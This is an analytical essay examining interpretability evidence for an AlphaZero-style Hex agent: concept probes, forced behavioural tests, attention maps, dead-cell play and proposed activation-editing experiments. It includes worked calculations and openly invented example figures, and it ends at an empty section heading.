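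A board-level probe could score equally well on two networks that represent bridges differently. One network might have a separate signal for each of the 176 possible placements of a bridge. A linear probe could accurately predict whether a bridge was present by adding up these signals and checking whether the total was high enough, but its output would not show where the bridge was, even though the network had that information. Another network might have a single signal for a bridge anywhere on the board. This signal could help the network estimate who was winning, but it couldn't help the agent locate the bridge and decide where to play. The difference also matters for interventions, because changing a signal that has no location gives no clear prediction about which move should change.

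Labels for individual cells would be more informative. For the cell d5, the label could be whether a black stone there would complete a bridge on which White has intruded. The neighbours of d5 form a ring, which in order is d4, e4, e5, d6, c6 and c5. The label is positive when three consecutive cells on this ring are black, white and black, for example when Black has d4 and e5 and White has e4.

No linear probe on the raw board can always predict this label correctly. A reply at d5 is needed when three consecutive neighbours are black, white, black and the other three are empty, but not when the three are white, black, black. Rotating each sequence through all six positions around d5 gives six positive boards and six negative ones. In each set, every neighbour is black twice and white once. A linear probe adds up a fixed contribution for each stone, so its scores must have the same total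 for both sets. But a probe that was always right would score every positive board above zero and every negative board at zero or below, so the totals could not be equal.

If a probe on a later layer predicted this label reliably, it would show that the network had computed where a reply was needed. The middle layers would provide the most interesting evidence, because the network computes its move probabilities from the last layer, and a probe there might only detect that the agent was about to play d5.

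### Attention maps from a larger Hex network

Some later evidence from Hex does concern particular cells. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional layers with Transformer blocks, which most language models use. A Transformer block gives each cell information from all the others, and numbers called attention weights determine how much comes from each. Plotting one cell's weights on the board shows where its information comes from.

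Ju and colleagues trained the network on 19×19 Hex with a variant of AlphaZero. It won 58.0% of its games against MoHex, compared with 50.4% for a similar network without Transformer blocks. They also presented attention maps from two positions. In one, the high weights fall on the black stones that Black needs for a winning connection across the board, not on the irrelevant ones. In the other, the high weights appear to highlight virtual connections.

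These two maps suggest that the network may keep track of which groups are connected and where. A board-level probe cannot show this. But the network has three Transformer blocks, each with four sets of attention weights, and each set gives a map for each of the 361 cells. That makes 4,332 maps for a single position, and some could resemble a Hex concept by chance. The same researchers trained a probe for ladders in Go and tested it on 166,500 positions, but they report no such test for virtual connections in Hex. A program that computes virtual connections could mark the relevant cells in thousands of positions, and researchers could check whether those cells consistently receive more attention than others nearby.

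Even a consistent match would not establish that the network uses virtual connections to choose its moves. Attention weights, unlike a probe, are part of the network's own computation, so they show where information can flow, but not what that information is or whether later layers respond to it. Ju and colleagues did not alter the attention weights to see whether the moves changed, so their maps are no stronger evidence of use than the probes are.

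## Testing whether the agent plays the connecting templates

A probe can show that the network contains information about bridges, but not how the agent responds when an opponent attacks one. Lovering and colleagues therefore ran forced tests on snapshots from throughout training. The agent can win these tests only by playing the template's moves.

### Building a forced test

Each test has a board, one or more forcing moves for the opponent, and the replies the agent should make. To build a bridge test, the researchers' program puts the template in a random place on an empty board and adds black stones that connect it to Black's two edges. Next, it runs lines of white stones from White's edges up to the template, so that White will win if Black fails to reply. Finally, it adds the fewest random stones needed to make the position legal.

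The bridge position described earlier is built this way. The template is the pair d4 and e5, with e4 and d5 empty. Black's stones on d1 to d3 and e6 to e9 connect it to rows 1 and 9, and White's stones on a5 to c5 and f4 to i4 approach it from both sides. That makes nine black stones and seven white ones. Black moves first in Hex, so Black should be one stone ahead when it is White's turn, and an extra white stone on h8 brings White to eight. White then plays e4, and the agent passes the test if it replies at d5.

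The researchers used 100 boards for each concept and repeated the tests with three seeds. If each seed produces new boards, each concept was tested on 300 boards. A pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and an agent that passed all 300 would very probably have a true failure rate below 1%. The 300 boards would also cover most of the 176 possible bridge placements.

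The tests follow the example of Allyson Ettinger, who used simple sentences to check whether a language model could handle negation. If a model fails when everything else is easy, it probably lacks the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient to establish that the agent has the concept.

### Pass rates during training

For each positive concept, the researchers tracked how often the raw policy passed, how often the search passed, and how often the right move stood out from the others. They measured the last of these with a z-score,

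z = (s − m) / σ,

where s is the score the search gives the right move before converting scores to probabilities, m is the average score over all moves, and σ is their standard deviation. They counted the boards on which z was greater than 1.

The z-score measure rises first, and the agent starts to do better on the tests about halfway through training. The search's pass rate increases before the raw policy's. The agent reaches what the researchers call an actionable understanding of the bridge about 60% of the way through training. By the end, it uses all the positive concepts to win games.

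The supplement to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* reports that three more of Jones's agents learn to use the positive concepts. One of them, with eight layers of 256 neurons, won only 77% of its games as black against MoHex, so an agent need not be the strongest to use them. In all four agents, playing strength increases as they start to use the concepts. This is consistent with the templates helping them win, but other things they learned at the same time could also have made them stronger.

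"Halfway through training" seems to mean halfway through the snapshots, since the charts begin at 5%, or one snapshot in 20. Jones saved snapshots at exponentially increasing amounts of compute, so most of the computing happened between the last few. For example, if each snapshot had taken 1.5 times as much compute as the one before, the tenth of 20 would come after less than 2% of the total. The agent may therefore have started to pass the tests very early, measured by compute.

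The researchers interpret the early rise in z-scores as a sign that the network first learns some "pre-conceptual" information, which later forms a usable concept. A simpler explanation is that when the right move's score rises steadily, it passes the z-score threshold well before the move becomes the agent's top choice. After White's move in the example, Black has 63 empty cells to choose from. If the moves' scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of them, or ten moves, will have a z-score above 1, and the best of the other 62 will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The z-score measure would therefore rise first even if the agent learned the bridge in one continuous process.

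### When the position is not forced

The supplement also reports tests in which the program leaves out the lines connecting the opponent to its edges. In the example, this removes White's stones from a5 to c5 and f4 to i4. White can still intrude at e4, but also taking d5 would not complete a chain, so Black may be able to ignore the intrusion and win another way.

The researchers ran this comparison for the bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span and edge concepts, and the pass rates were lower than on the forced boards. They explain that the agent does not always choose the fastest route to victory, because its training rewards winning however long it takes. When most moves lead to a win, it has little reason to prefer the shortest route. A failure on an unforced board therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has overlooked the bridge, so the researchers used forced boards for the main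 results.

The explanation is plausible and easy to check. The researchers could let the agent play on from each unforced board where it failed, against an opponent that immediately takes the bridge's other cell. If the agent still won nearly every game, ignoring the intrusion would have been harmless. If it often lost, some of the failures would be real mistakes.

The rates could also be lower because the agent knows nothing about bridges but always blocks an opponent who is about to win. Such an agent would do well on the forced boards and worse on the unforced ones, where there is no such threat to block. We cannot tell from the pass rates alone which explanation is right.

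### How often would a weak player pass?

The calculations that follow use the example position and are not results from the study. A player who chose among the 63 empty cells at random would find d5 with probability

1 / 63 ≈ 1.6%.

On 100 boards with 63 empty cells and one correct reply each, a player choosing cells at random would pass one or two tests. A test that requires two replies in a row, each with only one correct choice, is much harder to pass by luck. Each side has added a stone before the second reply, which leaves 61 empty cells, so the chance of getting both replies right is 1 / (63 × 61), or about 0.026%.

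Random play is a very low standard, however. Suppose a player looks only for empty cells that touch at least two black stones and at least two white ones. The example has three such cells, c4, d5 and f5, so a random choice among them would be right a third of the time. This player knows nothing about bridges, only that important cells tend to lie where the two colours meet. A pass rate of 30% on the bridge test would therefore be far above chance but still very weak evidence that the agent uses the concept. This simple rule would not explain the high pass rates late in training, but it may explain the first improvements.

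The number of replies a test requires also affects comparisons between concepts. An agent that makes each correct reply with probability 0.9 will pass 90% of tests that require one reply, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of tests that require four. A lower pass rate on ladders than on bridges could be due entirely to the ladder's length.

### What the search can find on its own

The right reply in the bridge test wins immediately, so a pass by the search is weak evidence about the network. But the search still has to try the move. A 64-node tree holds the current position and 63 others, just enough to try every reply in the example once. In practice, the search spends many of those nodes following up moves that the network rates highly. The search's pass rate was still rising in the middle of training, so it cannot have been finding the winning reply automatically from the beginning.

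The raw policy has to rate d5 highly without first trying the move and seeing that it wins. Its pass rate also rises during training, which shows that the network itself comes to favour the right replies. But the network learned those replies by imitating the search, which rated them highly because they won. It may therefore have learned to complete its own chain whenever one cell is missing, which would produce the same move.

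Templates that need several replies are a better test of both the network and the search. If Black needs two more stones to connect, a search without guidance from the network has to look three moves ahead, through Black's reply, White's next intrusion and Black's answer. There are 63 × 62 × 61 = 238,266 such sequences, far more than a 64-node search can cover. In the ladder escape described earlier, Black wins with its fourth stone, on the seventh move of the sequence. A search this small can find such a win only if the network guides it towards the right moves. The network could do this by evaluating each position separately, so finding the win would not show that it has a single concept of an escape.

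### Blocking the opponent's chain

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the forced tests. The researchers connect every template to the edges to make the right move clear, so all the tests could be read as "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain." An agent that had learned only to do this might pass them without distinguishing a bridge from a crescent.

They reply that the pass rates differ between concepts, which suggests that the differences between the concepts matter, although they admit that the rates are similar. They also argue that the agent would still have to use the concept as part of interrupting the chain.

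The argument about pass rates is not very strong, because tests for different concepts may also differ in how many replies they need, how close they are to an edge and how many stones are on the board. Any of these differences could change how often an agent passes. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare tests of different concepts that match in all these respects.

The argument that the agent must use the concept is stronger for some templates than for others. In the bridge test, d5 is the only empty cell that touches both of White's groups. An agent could find it by looking for the gap in White's chain, without noticing that d4 and e5 form a bridge. When White needs two or more stones to finish, there may be several places to block, and only some of them stop White. To choose correctly, the agent needs to know something about how Black's stones connect, which is what the larger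 templates describe.

The bridge test cannot avoid this problem, because of the geometry that rules out draws. If a stone on d5 would complete White's chain, any chain of Black's would have to cross it, and d5 is the only cell in it that White does not hold. Black therefore has no winning move anywhere else and must play d5 to survive. Blocking is right whenever the opponent is one stone from winning, so no board with such a threat can be used to detect an agent that only blocks.

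### Two boards for comparison

Researchers can still find out how much the bridge itself contributes by comparing the bridge test with boards that differ in one respect. The following two boards are not from the study.

Moving the black stone in the example position from e5 to d6 gives the first. This is the near miss described earlier, in which the two stones do not form a bridge. White could have won by playing d5, which would have given it two ways to reach f4. If White instead plays e4, as in the original test, Black again wins at once at d5, which links d4 to d6 and blocks White. The number of stones, the right reply and its immediate effect are the same as before, but there is no bridge.

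If the raw policy played d5 equally often on both boards, the bridge test would measure whether the network fills a gap in a chain. Playing d5 clearly more often with the bridge in place would be evidence that the pattern itself makes a difference. The probability that the raw policy assigns to d5 would be a more sensitive measure than the pass rate, because it can change even when the top choice stays the same.

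On the other board, filling the same gap is a mistake. Black has all of column g and White has all of row 7, except for g7, which is empty. Black also has d4 and e5, White also has c5 and e4, and d5 is empty. Each side has ten stones and it is Black's turn. All six neighbours of d5 are as they were in the bridge test after White's intrusion, but here Black wins by playing g7. If Black repairs the bridge at d5 instead, White takes g7 and completes row 7.

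An agent that automatically answered every intrusion on a bridge would lose here. An agent that checked whether the bridge mattered would win, but so would an agent that simply blocked the opponent. To distinguish the two winning agents, researchers would need positions where the opponent is still several moves from winning but only the bridge reply keeps Black's win. MoHex could help find such positions in the agent's own games.

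### Why play seems to improve before the probes do

The researchers also compared when the agent began to pass the tests with when the probes began to improve. They defined the start of improvement as the first snapshot where a test or probe scored 5% above its baseline. On average, the behavioural tests reached this point before the probes, although both levelled off near the end of training. The two ladder patterns are exceptions, because the probes detect them so easily.

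Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts, especially the internal templates, and that the network then learns them as it is trained to imitate the search. They point out that the network could instead have begun to represent bridges first, while learning to estimate who was winning, and that this could later have guided the search to the right moves.

Jones found that an agent given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much search, until it needed only a single node. At that rate, an agent would need about 35 times the training compute to play as well with a single node as it did with 64. This fits the idea of absorption, since the network evidently takes over work that the search did earlier. But the result concerns overall playing strength, so it doesn't show whether the network has absorbed any particular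 template.

It is less clear that the search discovers anything by itself, because the search procedure does not learn. It uses the same rules and 64 nodes at every snapshot, and only the network changes. If the search fails the bridge test at one snapshot and passes it at a later one, the improvement must come from the network, unless it comes from randomness in the search. The network may now give the right move a higher probability, or better estimate who is winning.

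The change can be very small. Suppose, as a simplification, that the search tries one move in each of 63 rounds, and draws it from the raw policy each time. If the right reply has probability p, the chance that the search tries it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁶³.

This is about 12% when p is 0.2% and about 96% when p is 5%. The search could therefore go from failing most tests to passing nearly all of them while the raw policy still gave the winning reply only a 5% chance. A linear probe might detect nothing new in the activations at that stage. On this account, the search turns a slight preference the network has already learned into a reliable move, and training on that move then strengthens the preference.

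Comparing the probes with the raw policy would be most useful, since both depend on the network alone. If the raw policy passed the bridge tests before the probes improved, the network would be choosing the right reply before it had a clear signal that the board contained a bridge. This is quite possible, because replying correctly requires information about particular cells, which the board-level probes did not test for.

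### Could the 5% criterion produce this order?

A 5% rise means different things for the tests and the probes because they start from different levels. A bridge test starts near 1.6% if the untrained agent plays at random, while a probe can't do much worse than 50% and may start higher.

If the criterion is relative, a pass rate of 1.6% only has to rise to 1.7%. One extra pass in 300 boards would be enough, so chance could make the agent seem to improve. A probe that started at 60% would have to reach 63%, which is less likely to happen by chance.

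If the criterion means five percentage points, the problem is smaller but remains. A test that rises from about 2% to 100% meets the criterion after 5% of its total improvement, while a probe that rises from 60% to 100% meets it after 12.5%. Suppose both follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, taking about 30% of training to go from 5% to 95% of their total improvement. The test would then seem to start improving before the probe by about 5% of training, or one snapshot out of 20, even though the agent was learning to play the concept and to encode it at exactly the same rate.

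The comparison also mixes different kinds of boards. The starting points for the internal templates combine short-term and long-term probes, but every forced test uses a template connected to the edges. If the long-term probes improved later, they would delay the probing average. Using only short-term probes would make the comparison fairer.

These effects could explain a gap of about one snapshot, but probably not a much longer one. Researchers could remove most of them by recording when each measure reached the same share of its total improvement, say 20%, and by repeating the calculation with the raw policy in place of the search. If the agent's play still improved first, the criterion would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

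### Learning the board and its patterns together

The network may first learn which cells are neighbours and then learn patterns such as the bridge, which might also explain the early rise in z-scores. To test this, the researchers took each cell's embedding from the network's first layer, ranked the other cells by how similar their embeddings were to it, and compared the ranking with true distances on the board.

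They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engines also use. It gives each cell in the ranking a gain g, which is larger for cells that are truly closer, and divides by a factor that grows with the position i in the list. The total is

DCG = Σ g(i) / log₂(i + 1).

Dividing this by the total for a perfect ranking gives a score of at most 1. Mistakes near the top of the list, where a cell's neighbours should be, lower the score most.

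The score first improved about halfway through training, after the agent had begun to do better on the behavioural tests. The researchers suggest that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel. According to the project page for *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, the timing rules out the simpler explanation that the agent learns the board before the concepts. The embeddings eventually matched the true neighbours and then diverged slightly, differing along the upper and lower edges in the final snapshot.

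The agent could answer an intrusion before similarity between its network's first-layer embeddings reflected which cells were adjacent. The search always has this information, because it uses the rules to decide when a chain is complete. The network could also have learned about adjacency in a form that embedding similarity does not capture, for example in how its later layers combine cells.

The 5% criterion is a particular problem here. The supplement plots the NDCG scores on a scale from 0.92 to 0.98, because even a poor ranking gets a high score. If the score rose from the bottom of that scale to the top, a relative increase of 5% would take it to 0.966, more than three quarters of the way up. The network could therefore have learned much of the board's structure before its score met the criterion, whereas the score on a behavioural test would meet it after a small fraction of its total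 rise. The result is good evidence that the embeddings were still developing when the agent began to use the templates, but much weaker evidence about which began to develop first.

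## Dead and captured cells, which the agent sometimes fills

In every test of a connecting template, the agent has a correct move to find. A player who understands dead and captured cells leaves them empty, so Lovering and colleagues had to look for moves that the agent should not make. These results are harder to interpret than those for templates.

### Dead cells and the useless triangle

In *A handicap strategy for Hex*, Henderson and Hayward (2015) define a cell as dead if changing its colour never changes the winner, however the other empty cells are filled. Equivalently, a dead cell lies on no minimal winning path, which is a winning chain that would break if it lost any one of its stones.

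The useless triangle is one of the simplest examples. Suppose d5 is empty and Black has four of its neighbours, c5, d4, e4 and e5. The other two neighbours, c6 and d6, are empty and touch each other, so the three empty cells form a triangle.

Black's four stones already form a chain, and any black stone on c6 or d6 would touch it directly, so a black stone on d5 would connect nothing new. A white stone on d5 could touch other white stones only on c6 and d6, which are already adjacent to each other. So neither player gains anything from d5, whatever happens elsewhere.

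A dead cell stays dead for the rest of the game, because the definition already covers every way of filling the remaining empty cells. Playing there amounts to passing, which in Hex is never better than a real move.

### Captured cells

Henderson and Hayward define a set of cells as captured by a player if that player can ensure that every cell in it ends up either dead or their own colour, even when the opponent moves first in the set.

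For example, in the simplest edge template, Black has a stone on d8, and c9 and d9 are empty. If White plays c9, Black answers at d9. White's stone then touches Black's stones on d8 and d9 and Black's edge, which counts as a row of black stones. Its only other neighbours, b9 and c8, touch each other. This is the useless triangle again, so White's stone is worthless. If White starts at d9, Black answers at c9 with the same result.

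Black can therefore treat c9 and d9 as already black. Hayward, Björnsson and colleagues (2004), in *Solving 7 × 7 Hex*, used this fact in a program that found the winner after each of the 49 possible opening moves on a 7×7 board. Whenever a player had a stone like the one on d8, the program filled in the two edge cells for that player. This left fewer moves to examine and did not change the winner.

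The cells of a bridge in the middle of the board are not necessarily captured. If White intrudes at e4 on the bridge between d4 and e5, Black's reply at d5 connects the black stones, but White's stone may still be useful, for example by linking white stones on e3 and f4. A virtual connection guarantees only that its owner can join the stones, while capture also guarantees that the opponent gains nothing from intruding.

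The main text of *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes a cell as captured if a player can make it dead. This is looser than Henderson and Hayward's definition because it includes cells that a player can kill only by moving first, which Henderson and Hayward call vulnerable. The supplement gives the stricter definition, in which the owner can wait for the opponent to intrude and then respond.

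### How hard dead cells are to recognise

Whether a cell is dead can depend on stones far away. *Dead Cell Analysis in Hex and the Shannon Game* (Björnsson, Hayward and colleagues, 2007) proved that recognising dead cells is NP-complete in the Shannon game, a generalisation of Hex in which one player tries to link two points of a network and the other tries to separate them. Nobody has found a method for such problems that stays fast as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

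Henderson and Hayward also credit the same work with a result for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing lines, where they describe the problem as co-NP-complete. The two terms differ because one applies to asking whether a cell is alive and the other to asking whether it is dead. A single minimal winning path through a cell proves that it is alive, and a program can check such a path quickly. Proving that a cell is dead requires ruling out every such path.

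Determining whether a cell is dead is manageable on a 9×9 board, but not by trying every possibility. If 40 cells are empty, there are 2³⁹ ways to fill the other 39, or about 550 billion. Hex programs save time by looking for small patterns in which a cell must be dead, and the study tests the agent on patterns like these. Each test cell is dead or captured because of a few stones around it, so the difficulty of the general problem does not explain the agent's failures.

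*New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) added two more kinds of cell that a program can fill without changing who wins. The Hex study counts only moves in the cells of its own templates, so the agent may also waste moves that the test does not record.

### The test and its result

For each of the two concepts, the researchers made boards containing the template and let the agent play both sides until the game ended. The agent passed the test if neither side ever filled the template's cells. The test had no forcing moves or correct replies.

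The agent improved during training, but at the end it still made a pointless move in about 25% of the tests. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* reports that the negative concepts, "especially dead cells", were less well encoded and used than the others. Its supplement charts the results for three more of Jones's agents and concludes that AlphaZero does not fully use these concepts.

With 100 boards, a rate of 25% has a standard error of

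√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 33%. With 300 boards, 100 for each seed, the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval is about 20% to 30%. Either way, the agent clearly does fill these cells.

Some of these moves in captured cells may be harmless even in a close game. If White plays c9 in the example above and Black has to answer at d9, it is White's turn again and neither player has lost a turn. Players often make such forcing moves before playing elsewhere. If Black fills c9 without being attacked, Black does lose a turn, but the test counts both kinds of move as failures.

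### How often would a random player fill the cell?

The study does not report how a random player would do on this test, and the result means little without that figure. Suppose that 40 cells are empty and the game lasts another 12 moves. If both sides play at random, they fill 12 of the 40 cells, so the chance that a particular dead cell is among them is

12 / 40 = 30%.

The agent's 25% would then be only slightly better than chance. A random player would pass a bridge test less than 2% of the time, so a 75% pass rate would be a much greater achievement on bridges than on dead cells.

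The chance level also depends on how many cells are being counted. With two captured cells, two players moving at random would fill at least one about 52% of the time in the same 12 moves. So if the agent filled captured cells as often as dead ones, it would be avoiding captured cells much more, relative to chance.

Even the improvement during training could simply come from shorter games. Good players finish sooner, so they have fewer chances to fill any given cell. On a board with 60 empty cells, for example, an untrained agent might play 45 more moves and a trained one 15. If the dead cell is as likely as any other to be filled, the failure rate falls from 75% to 25%, although the agent has learned nothing about dead cells.

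To correct for this, researchers could pick a live cell on each board as a comparison and count how often the agent fills it in the same games. They could also report the rate per move. Over 12 moves, a failure rate of 25% means a chance of about 2.4% per move. An agent that draws its moves from the search policy, instead of always taking the top choice, could fail this often even if it gave the dead cell very little probability on each move.

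### Nothing in training rewards a quicker win

Lovering and colleagues write that the agent is sometimes "either blind or agnostic to a winning move". For dead cells, being blind would mean the agent cannot tell that a move there is worthless, while being agnostic would mean that wasting the move does not matter to it. The researchers suggest that the agent may be willing to play in dead cells when doing so doesn't change the outcome.

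The agent is plausibly indifferent to wasted moves, because the result z in the loss formula is +1 for every win, however late it comes. If Black is certain to win and first fills a dead cell, z is still +1, and a perfectly trained value estimate would be +1 both before and after the wasted move. The formula has no discount for later wins. If each extra move multiplied the reward by 0.99, a win delayed by one turn for each side would be worth only 98% as much.

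The search does not correct the habit either. Suppose every move leads to a certain win, so Q(a) is the same for all of them. The standard search rule then chooses the move with the highest p(a) / (1 + n(a)), which keeps the number of tries for each move roughly proportional to its raw-policy probability. If the network gives the quickest win 30% and a dead cell 10%, a search of 64 rounds tries the quickest win about 19 times and the dead cell about 6.

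The search policy **π** therefore ends up close to the raw policy **p**. Training moves **p** towards **π**, but since the two already agree, this barely changes the network. A tendency to fill dead cells in won positions can then persist however long training continues.

In a close game, the same training does discourage wasted moves. If filling a dead cell lets the opponent win, the search should give that move a lower value and a lower probability. The agent could learn from such games to prefer useful moves without learning what makes a cell dead.

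### Two endgames that took too long

The supplement describes two positions in which the agent delays a win. The researchers worked out the first by hand. Black can complete its chain immediately, but another move forms a bridge and wins a turn later. In most of 100 runs on this position, the agent's search gave the slower move the higher probability. The immediate win had a value of 1, so the search had found it, but the agent was indifferent to winning sooner.

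MoHex would finish the game at once, but only because its programmers gave it a rule that makes it connect the winner's stones, so its quicker finish is not evidence that it understands the position better.

The second position comes from a self-play game. Black has one bridge to the top edge, one in the middle and one to the bottom edge, so it is certain to win. Six moves, two for each bridge, bring the win closer. But the agent sometimes plays elsewhere, in a cell that makes no real difference. The estimated values of all Black's moves are above 0.99, so they give the search little basis for preferring one.

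From this position, 49 out of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary. Black needs three more stones, so this corresponds to about a 20% chance of wasting each turn, if that chance is constant. The 49% has a standard error of 5 points and applies only to this position, not to the agent's play in general.

The researchers compare this behaviour with AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, in which commentators called the program's move 167 "slack". Like the Hex agent, AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not to win by more or sooner.

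These examples make indifference a credible explanation for the filled dead cells, but they do not test it directly. The slower move in the first endgame was useful because it formed a bridge, so a player who knew exactly which cells were dead could still make it.

### Why the self-play test cannot tell blindness from indifference

With perfect play, a Hex position is a win for Black whoever moves next, a win for White whoever moves next, or a win for the player whose turn it is. Filling a dead cell has the same effect as passing, so it can turn a win into a loss only in the third case. In the first two, the wasted move doesn't change who wins.

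The self-play test mixes all these situations. The agent plays both sides, so if it played perfectly, about half of its moves would come from a side that was already losing. Many of the winning side's moves could also be free, especially near the end. If the agent makes all its pointless moves in these two situations, it may recognise dead cells but fill them when nothing is at stake, or it may be unable to recognise them but know better moves whenever the game is close. The score would be the same either way.

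The agent may fill dead cells because its network doesn't recognize them, or because filling them loses nothing in a decided game. The second explanation could partly account for the first, since training would put less pressure on the network to learn which cells are dead if filling them didn't change the result.

### A position in which a wasted move loses

A better test would use positions in which filling a dead cell turns a winning position into a losing one. The following pair of boards is not from the study.

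The first board uses the crossing lines from an earlier example. Black has column g and White has row 7, except for the empty cell g7, so whoever plays there wins. Each side has eight stones, and it is Black's turn.

The other board is the same except that the stones on f7 and g8 have swapped colours, so Black has f7 and White has g8. This makes g7 dead. Its black neighbours, f7 and g6, already touch each other, and so do its white neighbours, g8 and h7. Its two empty neighbours, f8 and h6, each touch one of the black stones and one of the white stones, so a stone on g7 would connect nothing new.

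Black can still win, for example by playing f8. That stone touches f7 and can reach the bottom edge through e9 or f9. But if Black spends the move on g7, White plays e9 and wins. From then on, White can answer any black move in one of these pairs by taking the other cell:

- f8 and f9
- e8 and d9
- d8 and c9
- c8 and b9
- b8 and a9

The pair f8 and f9 connects e9 to g8 and so to column i. The other four ensure that e9 connects either to White's stones on row 7 or along the bottom row to column a.

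White needs at least two more stones to win when Black chooses its move, so an agent that only blocks immediate threats would have nothing to block. Both boards also have stones in the same cells. If the raw policy strongly favoured g7 on both, the network would be failing to detect that the cell had died. If the policy instead shifted from g7 to a winning move such as f8, the network would be responding correctly to the difference, at least in this case.

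Researchers would need many such positions, preferably from the agent's own games. They could search those games for dead cells and use a Hex solver to find who wins with Black to move and who wins with White to move. A position is suitable if the player to move wins in both cases, because filling a dead cell is the same as passing. For captured cells, the test should count only moves by the owner, since an opponent's move there may force a reply.

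The computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta already has the necessary tools. In April 2012, its solver finished working out the winner after every 9×9 opening, and the group has released a version of the code. Mid-game positions have far fewer continuations, so they should be much easier to solve.

The researchers could then compare how often the agent fills dead cells in close positions and in decided ones. Suppose the rate in decided positions is 2.4% of moves, as calculated above. If the rate were the same in close positions, 300 of them would produce about seven such moves, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand. Seeing none would be strong evidence that the agent fills dead cells only when doing so doesn't affect the result. If it kept filling dead cells and losing from winning positions, indifference between moves that lead to the same result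 could not fully explain the behavior.

A low rate in close positions would not show whether the agent recognises dead cells or merely sees a better move. Pairs like the one above would help, because the same cell is dead on one board and the winning move on the other. To play both boards well, the agent has to notice what has changed around the cell rather than rely on a general preference for that part of the board.

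### Are these concepts "decodable but unused"?

The description fits dead and captured cells better than it fits bridges, but neither half of it is well established. The lower probe scores for these cells suggest that the network encodes them less well than the connecting patterns, which would also help explain why the agent takes less account of them when it plays. If so, the problem is partly weak information, rather than the agent ignoring clear information.

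The probe scores may also understate what the network encodes. A useless triangle can surround any of the 49 cells away from the edge in six orientations, which makes 588 placements for the two colours together, compared with 352 for bridges. With about 1,250 positive boards for each concept, a probe would see fewer examples of each placement. This could lower its score if the network used a separate signal for each one. (These counts come from the geometry of the board, not from the study.)

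The agent leaves dead and captured cells alone in about three quarters of the tests, so it is too strong to call these concepts "unused". But that figure doesn't establish that the agent uses them, since a player who knew nothing about dead cells might do nearly as well. Until researchers measure the chance level and test positions where a wasted move loses, the evidence shows only that the network encodes these concepts less clearly than the connecting patterns, and that the agent sometimes fills the cells, possibly only when doing so does no harm.

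## Intervening on the encoded concept

The 2022 paper *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* contains no interventions, so it does not show whether the decoded information helps to produce a move. It acknowledges, for example, that it did not show that when the network misreads a template on a particular board, the agent then misplays that template. Two searches of arXiv, one limited to papers from 2025 onwards, found no later experiment that edits the activations of a Hex network. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, where an informal attempt might have appeared.

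Researchers could fill part of this gap without editing the network, by comparing errors board by board. In an invented example, a probe misses the bridge on 30 of 300 forced boards, and the raw policy fails on 12 of those 30 (40%) but only 27 of the other 270 (10%). This difference would link recognition to play, but a crowded board might cause both kinds of error independently. To rule that out, researchers have to change the encoded concept while keeping the board the same.

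### Three ways to edit an activation

Researchers can change a probe's score, w·h + b, by editing the activations h along the direction w. They can then run the network's remaining layers on the edited activations.

Removal brings the score to zero, where the probe favours neither answer. The edited activations are

h − ((w·h + b) / |w|²) w,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Reversal subtracts twice as much, which turns a score of 5 into −5:

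h − 2 ((w·h + b) / |w|²) w.

Patching copies in the component along w from a matched board, which resembles the original but lacks the concept. If m stands for the activations on the matched board, the edited activations are

h + ((w·m − w·h) / |w|²) w,

and the probe's score becomes the same as on the matched board.

A layer of the Hex network has 512 activations, but an invented layer with three can show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1, so that |w|² = 9, and let h = (6, −1, 3). The score is w·h + b = 12 + 1 + 6 − 1 = 18. Removal subtracts 2w, which leaves (2, 1, −1) and a score of 0. Reversal subtracts 4w, which leaves (−2, 3, −5) and a score of −18. If the score on the matched board is −9, patching subtracts 3w, which leaves (0, 2, −3) and a score of −9.

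### Editing the bridge

In the bridge position used throughout, Black has d4 and e5, White has just intruded at e4, and Black must reply at d5. The edit should use the single-cell probe described earlier, which detects whether d5 is the reply to an intrusion, rather than one of the study's board-level probes.

For the matched board, researchers could move White's stone from e4 to h2. The number of stones stays the same, but the bridge is intact, and d5 is no longer the only winning move.

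They would then measure how strongly the raw policy favours d5, what value the network gives the position, and which move the agent plays after search. For the raw policy, the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are more informative than the probability p. The network gives each cell a score before converting the scores to probabilities, and raising one cell's score by some amount raises that cell's log-odds by the same amount.

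The table shows what the results might look like if the network used the signal. All the figures are invented.

| Edit | Probe's score | p(d5) | Log-odds of d5 | Value for Black | Move after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.90 | 2.20 | +0.9 | d5 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | +0.5 | d5 |
| Patching | −9 | 0.35 | −0.62 | +0.2 | d5 |
| Reversal | −18 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.2 | d5 |
| Random direction, same length as reversal | about 18 | 0.88 | 1.99 | +0.9 | d5 |

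The log-odds fall further as the edit gets larger, while a random edit of the same length does almost nothing. That pattern would be good evidence that the raw policy depends on the signal. The researchers should also check the other cells, because if every strong move lost probability, the edit would have disrupted the network in general rather than changed what the network encodes about d5.

A weak effect would be harder to interpret because d5 also blocks White's chain, and editing the bridge signal could leave the blocking response intact. Researchers should repeat the experiment on the unforced version of the board, without White's stones on a5 to c5 and f4 to i4. Black may then have other winning moves, so the test should measure the change in the log-odds of d5 instead of scoring the agent's move as a pass or fail.

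The same method works for negative concepts. In the pair of boards where g7 is the winning move on the first and dead on the second, researchers could patch the dead-cell signal for g7 from the second board into the first. If the network uses that signal, the probability it assigns to playing g7 should fall.

### Editing before or during the search

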